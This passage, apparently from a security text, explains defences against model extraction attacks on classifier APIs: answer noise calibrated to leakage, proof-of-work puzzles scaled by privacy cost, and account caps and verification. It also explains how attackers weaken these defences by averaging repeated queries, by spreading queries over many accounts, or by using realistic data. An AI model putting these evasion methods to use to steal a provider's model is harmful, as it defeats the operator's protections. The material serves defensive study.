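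The 2019 results move towards this balance. With 1,000 queries, about 90% of answers were correct and the copy agreed with the target on about 62% of inputs. By 20,000 queries, both figures had moved towards 80%.

The argument depends on the rival model being plausible. An attacker who knows that the target is linear can rule the rival out, because reversing the labels in a strip on both sides of a straight boundary doesn't produce another straight boundary. The attacker may then do better than the balance suggests. When Xian and colleagues optimised an attacker's queries in a test with handwritten 2s and 8s, the copy usually agreed with the target more often than the altered answers did.

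### Adding noise as the model leaks

Yan and colleagues proposed adjusting the noise to how much the model has already revealed. Their monitor compares each query and answer with the training data, subtracts what earlier queries had already revealed, and adds the result to a running total L. The operator sets the largest acceptable total, L_t. The next answer then gets

ε = √(s · (L_t − L))

where s is a constant that spreads the overall privacy budget over the range from 0 to L_t. In their example curve, L_t is 10 and s is 0.1. Applied to the boundary layer, this gives a 16% chance of a wrong answer in the zone at the start, 21% when L reaches 5, and 30% when it reaches 9. At 10, every answer there is a coin toss.

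The test used an attack that repeats each query and averages the noise away. With a fixed ε of 1, the original layer gave little protection, and the copies were nearly as good as copies of an undefended model. With the monitor, the copies' accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, which is close to guessing for a two-class model. The service's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings.

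The comparison is unfair to the 2019 design because it assumes fresh noise each time a query is repeated, whereas that design returns the stored answer. It still shows what happens if an operator doesn't store answers. Yan and colleagues also concede that their defence mainly slows extraction rather than eliminating it.

The monitor assigns more leakage to queries that resemble the training data, but ordinary customers send such queries all the time. If the running total covers the whole service, honest customers will push it to the limit and everyone's answers will get worse. If each account has its own total, an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

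### Making queries cost computation

A provider can require customers to do more computation for each answer instead of making the answers less accurate. Dziedzic and colleagues require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives each prediction. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's program must find an ending that makes a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length code, produce a code starting with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work. The server can check a solution with a single calculation.

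The difficulty depends on how much the account's queries have revealed, which the operator estimates as follows:

1. Split the training data and train a separate model on each part. The experiments used 250 of these models for digits and house numbers, and 50 for CIFAR-10.
2. Let them vote on each query. The query's privacy cost is low if they agree and high if they don't.
3. Add up the costs for the account and compare the total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries.
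4. Increase the puzzle's difficulty as the difference grows.

Privacy loss is higher when the vote is close because a small amount of noise could change the winner. If 250 models split 240 to 10, the method's noise has almost no chance of changing the result. If they split 130 to 120, the chance is 24%. Queries near the boundary should therefore tend to cause more privacy loss.

Dziedzic and colleagues report that attackers' privacy cost grew up to 7 times as fast as ordinary users'. The gap was smaller over the complete attacks in their main comparison, where the largest was about 2.7 times per query. But the required work grows exponentially with the difference, so a moderate gap in cost can still produce a long delay. The table shows how many times longer querying took with the puzzles:

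| Who sends the queries | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MixMatch, with pictures like the training data | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient steps from a few such pictures | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Unrelated photographs | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Artificial images | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

MixMatch was slowed no more than an ordinary user, because its queries came from the same source as the user's. It was also the most successful attack, and its CIFAR-10 copy reached 91.7% accuracy after 8,000 queries. The attack that steps towards the boundary was hardly slowed on two of the three tasks. Its copies were poor, with accuracies between 26% and 81%, though they might still be good enough for evasion. The defence is mainly useful against attackers who have no realistic data.

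Even the largest slowdown is a modest obstacle. Sending 10,000 unrelated photographs to the digit model took 74 seconds without the puzzles and just under six hours with them. A limit of 200 queries a day would stretch the same attack to 50 days. The attacker can also shorten the delay by using faster or additional machines, while an honest customer with an old computer waits longer. The operator has to run up to 250 extra models on every query.

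### When the delay follows the account

The puzzles get harder as an account's excess cost accumulates, so an attacker can reduce the work by using more accounts. In Dziedzic and colleagues' formula, the time is 1.0075^x, where x is the excess, so it doubles with every additional 93 units. An account with an excess of 930 would face about 1,000 times the starting work per query. If the attacker spread the same queries over ten accounts, each would end with an excess of 93 and face only twice the starting work.

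Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the defence still holds because every account has to solve puzzles. They suggest, as future work, setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, so that splitting queries across accounts would not reduce an attacker's work. However, an ordinary customer with one difficult case would then face the same puzzle as an attacker, and the provider would lose the accumulated evidence that distinguishes them. Another option is to apply the puzzles to a group of linked accounts, provided there is good evidence that they are linked.

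They also tested attackers who tried to choose queries with low privacy costs. Selecting inputs that looked easy usually produced a worse copy. An attacker with realistic data and exact knowledge of the privacy costs gained almost nothing by choosing among queries, since their costs were all similar. But that attacker's costs were already about the same as an ordinary user's.

No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested boundary noise or calibrated puzzles against adaptive attackers on classifiers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares defences for language models and includes attackers who rewrite the answers before training on them, but its adaptive tests concern whether an owner can still prove where a copy came from. *Let Them Steal* (2026) concludes that defences of both kinds trade security against usefulness and are hard to deploy where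 quality matters.

### Responding to an alarm

The simplest selective response is to slow the flagged account. Adding a minute to each answer does little against an attacker who runs many searches in parallel, but a cap on the account's total queries limits all of them. A cap leaves every answer correct, so an operator can easily reverse a cap imposed by mistake, although a customer with an urgent batch may still lose money.

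*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* also describes defences that alter answers only for abnormal queries. Mei and colleagues returned random labels for suspicious queries, which worked well against attackers using unrelated pictures. Most customers still get unaltered answers, but those whom the detector wrongly flags may act on false answers without knowing it. For credit or medical decisions, refusing to answer is safer than giving a false answer.

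Verification means asking customers who they are and what their queries are for. It can clear an unusual but honest customer, such as an auditor, which noise and delay can't do. It also makes replacement accounts harder to open if the provider checks identities before granting large allowances. A dishonest customer can lie about the purpose, so the provider should compare the reply with the query log. For example, a lender that claims to send real applications shouldn't need to send hundreds with incomes that differ by a few pence.

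Suspending an attacker stops further queries, but the attacker keeps what they have already learned and now knows they were detected. Zheng and colleagues add that a provider who accounts for possible collusion has to judge all customers' queries together, which could raise many false alarms and end up shutting down the service.

A rough calculation can help decide which responses an alarm justifies. In the earlier base-rate example, a detector flagged 100 honest accounts and 10 attackers. Acting on all of them is worthwhile only if the damage prevented per attacker is more than 10 times the harm per honest customer. A temporary cap may pass that test, but suspension probably won't. The second check in that example leaves 5 honest accounts, so the damage prevented per attacker only has to exceed half the harm per honest customer. Even then, a third of the suspended customers would be innocent,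 so a person should review each case and customers should have a quick way to appeal.
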